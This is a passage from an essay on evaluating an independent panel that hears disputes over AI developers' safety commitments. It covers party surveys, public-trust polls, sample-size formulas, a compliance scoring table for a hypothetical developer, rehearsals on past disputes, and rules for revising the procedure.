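Researchers should ask parties to rate their hearing just after it ends and again after the ruling, because losing can lower the rating. Suppose that across 40 cases, winners rate their hearings 7.6 out of ten on average after the ruling, and losers 5.2. If both groups gave 7.0 before the ruling, they were equally content with the hearing, and losing lowered the losers' average by 1.8 points. If the losers had already given 5.0 at that stage, the panel would probably have a problem with its hearings. Some losers might have guessed from the panel's questions that they were going to lose, though, so researchers should also ask each side how likely it thinks it is to win.

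That question also helps to show how bad a loss was. *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (Casper, Tyler and Fisher, 1988) used interviews with men charged with felonies in Baltimore, Detroit and Phoenix, held shortly after the arrest and again when the case was over. It predicted each man's sentence from the seriousness of the charge, his criminal record, his time in jail before the case ended, and whether he had a trial or pleaded guilty. The gap between the predicted and actual sentence was one measure of how well he had done. By the same logic, a developer that gave itself a 20% chance of winning has lost less than one that expected to win.

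Casper and his co-authors found that fair procedure mattered to defendants' satisfaction even when they faced prison, which is some evidence that it matters when the stakes are high. But they analyzed only the 411 men who were convicted. They left out men whose cases were dismissed, because many of them had never had a lawyer or properly appeared before a judge. A panel that surveys only the parties it heard would make a worse omission, because the complainants it turned away may be angrier than the parties who lost after a hearing.

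People who are asked twice may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes an experiment in which 111 students stood trial on a charge they knew to be false, and the researchers asked about the trial either before or after the verdict. A panel with hundreds of cases could ask half the parties twice and the rest only after the ruling, but a panel with five cases a year should ask everybody twice and accept that risk.

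This kind of survey has proved practical in courts. Indisputably's *Shestowsky's Study Supports Value of Lawyers' Early Education of Clients* (2022) reports that the law professor Donna Shestowsky surveyed litigants in California, Oregon and Utah soon after their cases began and interviewed them again later. *The Effect of Attendance on Litigant Perceptions of Fairness* (Shack, 2020) describes her finding that attending a procedure affects how fair litigants think it is. Researchers should therefore record who attended and keep their answers separate from those of executives who read a summary.

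The wording of the answer choices matters too. In a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents that Tyler and Mentovich describe, everyone denied ever shoplifting. The researchers then offered finer choices near the "never" end of the scale, which made it easier to admit to a little. A developer asked whether it intends to comply will likewise say yes, so the choices should include respectable ways of saying "not entirely". They should also be balanced, unlike the usual scale on the Norwegian Citizen Panel, shown in *S.I. 11 Worded answer scale*, which has four degrees of fairness and only one answer for people who think something was unfair.

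These questions fit the 60-day timetable:

| When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Day 21, before the hearing | How likely do you think you are to win? | 0 to 100% |
| Day 36, after the hearing | Leaving aside who wins, how fair or unfair was the way the panel heard this case? | Very fair, somewhat fair, somewhat unfair, very unfair |
| Day 67, a week after the ruling | The same question again | The same |
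| Day 67, for a developer that lost | What do you expect to do about the ruling? | Carry it out on time, carry it out late, carry out part of it, wait for a court order |
| Day 90, after the deadline for appeals | Did you want to challenge anything but decide not to? Why? | Own words |

An outside researcher should collect the answers and keep them from the panel until any appeal is over, because people are unlikely to criticize a judge who is still deciding their case.

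### Whom the public trusts already

Before testing how the public reacts to rulings, designers should know whom people already trust. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reported that when Americans could pick three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organization, and 17% trusted none of the choices.

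People can think poorly of the government and still prefer it to the companies, so poll answers depend heavily on the choices offered. In a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, reported in Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 49% thought the government should have the final say in safety disputes, and 15% thought the companies should. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic, so more than half chose neither.

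Many people may have no firm view. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 Americans whom they would most trust to manage advanced AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above". Partnerships between countries, or between governments and companies, were the most popular of the other options. In Britain, NatCen found that 58% wanted an independent regulator to make sure AI is used safely, but that adults under 45 leaned toward oversight by the companies.

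The polls are encouraging for an independent panel, but their questions were about trust in general, not about a ruling people disliked. Someone who wants independent experts in charge may change her mind when they clear a company she thinks is dangerous.

### An experiment on the public

A survey experiment can test this before the panel hears a real case. It should compare two procedures that the designers are seriously considering. In one version, three people without ties to AI companies vote after hearing advice from experts who have such ties. In the other, the experts themselves vote. Each version ends with a finding that the developer either broke its commitment or did not, and researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the four combinations.

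Participants first read about an invented case, such as Lantern's complaint about Northmere's Tern model. Researchers ask them, "Which result would you prefer?", and include "no preference" as an answer. Participants then read how the panel works and rate its fairness. After reading the result, they rate the panel's fairness again. Finally, they answer two questions about acceptance: "Should both sides now treat this matter as settled?" and "Would you support or oppose a politician who promised to overturn this ruling?"

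The number of participants depends on how small an effect the designers want to detect. The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average). The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80% power). Halving d quadruples the number of people needed.

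Designers may also want to know whether the better procedure helps losers more than winners. Testing this interaction means estimating the procedure's effect on each side and subtracting one from the other, so the errors of both estimates add up. Each of the four groups (winners and losers under each procedure) needs 31.4 ÷ d² people, where d is the gap between the two effects.

| What the experiment should detect | People per group | Total |
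|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 between two procedures | 393 | 786 |
| A difference of 0.1 between two procedures | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| A gain of 0.2 for losers and none for winners | 785 | 3,140 |
| A gain of 0.2 for losers and 0.1 for winners | 3,140 | 12,560 |

If the researchers are interested only in losers, they need 393 under each procedure, or 786 in total. Because the result is random, about half of the people with a preference will lose, so the experiment needs 1,572 such people. If a fifth of the public has no preference, the researchers must recruit 1,965 people.

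Even that may be too few. In the Swedish experiments, changing the procedure raised acceptance by about 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the standard deviation of people's answers is a quarter of the scale, the effect is 0.16 standard deviations, and the researchers would need about 3,100 people to detect it. A body that may rule on products worth billions of dollars can afford this. With 300 people, the researchers would probably detect no effect, and the designers might wrongly conclude that the procedure doesn't matter.

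### A record of what developers do

These methods don't work for developers because there are too few of them. Suppose twelve developers each lost a ruling, six under one procedure and six under another. By the same formula, the panel could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than a change in procedure is likely to produce.

The panel should instead record what each losing developer does over the following year. Tyler and Mentovich suggest checking what people say about their own compliance against records kept by others, such as police data on arrests. A panel can likewise see most of what it needs from outside the company. The table shows Northmere's scores in the version of the Tern case that it lost, in which the panel gave it 30 days to have the model tested and publish the result.

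| What to record | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | Northmere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | None | Appeals but complies meanwhile | Appeals and refuses to comply | No appeal: 2 |
| Remedy | On time | Late | Not done | Done in 19 days: 2 |
| Framework wording | As strong as before | Weaker, after outside consultation | Weaker, without consultation | New test only if Northmere "considers it useful": 0 |
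| Information it volunteers | As much as before | Less | Only what the law requires | Two reports a quarter, down from eight: 1 |
| Public statements | Accepts the ruling or disagrees with its reasons | Calls the panel unfair without saying how | Urges others to ignore it | "We disagree, but we will run the test": 2 |

Northmere gets a fairly high total, seven points out of ten, even though it complied only where everybody was looking and then removed the promise it had lost the case over. The panel should therefore always publish the five scores, not just the total.

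An appeal lowers the score by only one point if the developer complies in the meantime, because appealing is very different from defying the panel. The fourth row requires a count from the year before the ruling and a count for other developers over the same period. If every company has started sharing less, the ruling may not be the cause. Two people who did not sit on the panel should score each case independently, using rules written before the first case.

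Tyler and Mentovich note that people often comply while an authority is present and go back to their old behavior when it leaves. A check on day 30 can't detect this, so the panel's staff should check again, unannounced, at six months and a year to see whether Northmere tested its next model.

### Where complainants go next

A ruling usually doesn't require a losing complainant to do anything, so the panel should look at whether the complainant brings its next accusation back to the panel or takes it to a newspaper, a court or a state attorney general.

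This is better evidence than asking whether the complainant would use the panel again, but people's reasons for choosing a procedure make it harder to interpret. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999), in *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution*, asked 774 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to rate seven ways of dealing with an imagined quarrel, from ignoring it to arbitration. The students also described a real dispute and said how likely they were to handle a similar one the same way. They preferred methods they expected to get them what they wanted before a dispute, but afterward they judged a method mainly by how they had been treated.

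A watchdog's return to the panel is much stronger evidence that the panel treated it well if it lost its last case than if it won, because a winner may return expecting to win again. Even a watchdog that lost may return because it has nowhere else to go.

Suppose ten complainants lose. Over the next two years, four bring another case to the panel, three take their next accusation to the press, and three make no further accusations. Four of the seven who made another accusation therefore returned to the panel. Staff should phone the three who made none, because they may have had no new complaint or may have given up on complaining.

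### Rehearsing on old disputes

A rehearsal lets developers and watchdogs experience a draft procedure before designers ask them to comment on it. Without one, if people choose procedures by the result they expect, the comments will mostly reflect which rules each side thinks it would win under.

The designers would choose three disputes whose documents are public, such as OpenAI's disagreement with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, xAI's release of a model that scored badly on an honesty test, and Google's decision not to repeat its evaluations. Two separate panels would hear each dispute, with the 60-day schedule shortened to two days. In one hearing, people from the industry would defend the company and people from watchdogs would accuse it. In the other, they would swap roles.

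An industry lawyer playing the watchdog may find that a week is too short to answer a developer's technical records. A campaigner defending the company may find that the notice didn't say clearly enough what the company was accused of. Either complaint would be more persuasive from someone who normally benefits from the problem. Participants should rate the hearing before and after the ruling, as real parties would, and then explain how they would have cheated.

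Each dispute also produces two rulings on the same documents. If the rulings differ, the designers should find out whether the panels read the commitment differently, believed different evidence, or were swayed by a better advocate.

A rehearsal can't show how people will behave when a model's release is at stake. The panelists may also know about the real dispute and have an opinion on it. Passing a rehearsal is therefore weak evidence that a procedure works, but failing one is a good reason to delay the first case.

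### When to change the procedure

The designers should write down in advance which results would lead them to make changes. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain away bad results, as a developer might with a failed safety test.

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Losers already rate the hearing much lower than winners do before the ruling | The hearing treats some parties worse | Find the step they object to and change it |
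| Ratings are equal before the ruling and far apart afterward | People dislike losing | Keep the hearing, and check that rulings answer the loser's best argument |
| Two rehearsal panels disagree about the same documents | The rules leave too much to the members | Tighten the rules on wording or proof |
| Two of the first five losing developers weaken the commitment within a year | The remedy is easy to escape | Order losers to keep the commitment for a year |
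| Most losing complainants take their next accusation elsewhere | They no longer trust the panel | Interview them, and review how the panel chooses its members |
| A large experiment finds that an expensive feature adds less than 0.1 standard deviations to public acceptance | The public hardly notices it | Keep it only if it makes rulings more accurate |

The thresholds are judgment calls, and a panel with few cases will sometimes react to bad luck. The designers should refuse any change that makes rulings more popular but less accurate, such as ruling for each side in turn.

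It is easy to mistake silence for acceptance. A developer may decide not to appeal because the penalty is small, then quietly lobby to cut the panel's funding. A watchdog may have run out of money to appeal. An employee who reported a breach may fear losing her job, and a small company that builds on the developer's model may fear losing access to it. "No appeal" in the conduct record should therefore count for little until the other four rows are complete. The day 90 question about challenges that people decided not to make is the most direct way to learn why they stayed silent. If several losers answer that an appeal would have cost too much or taken too long, the panel should fix its appeals process before treating a low number of appeals as a good sign.
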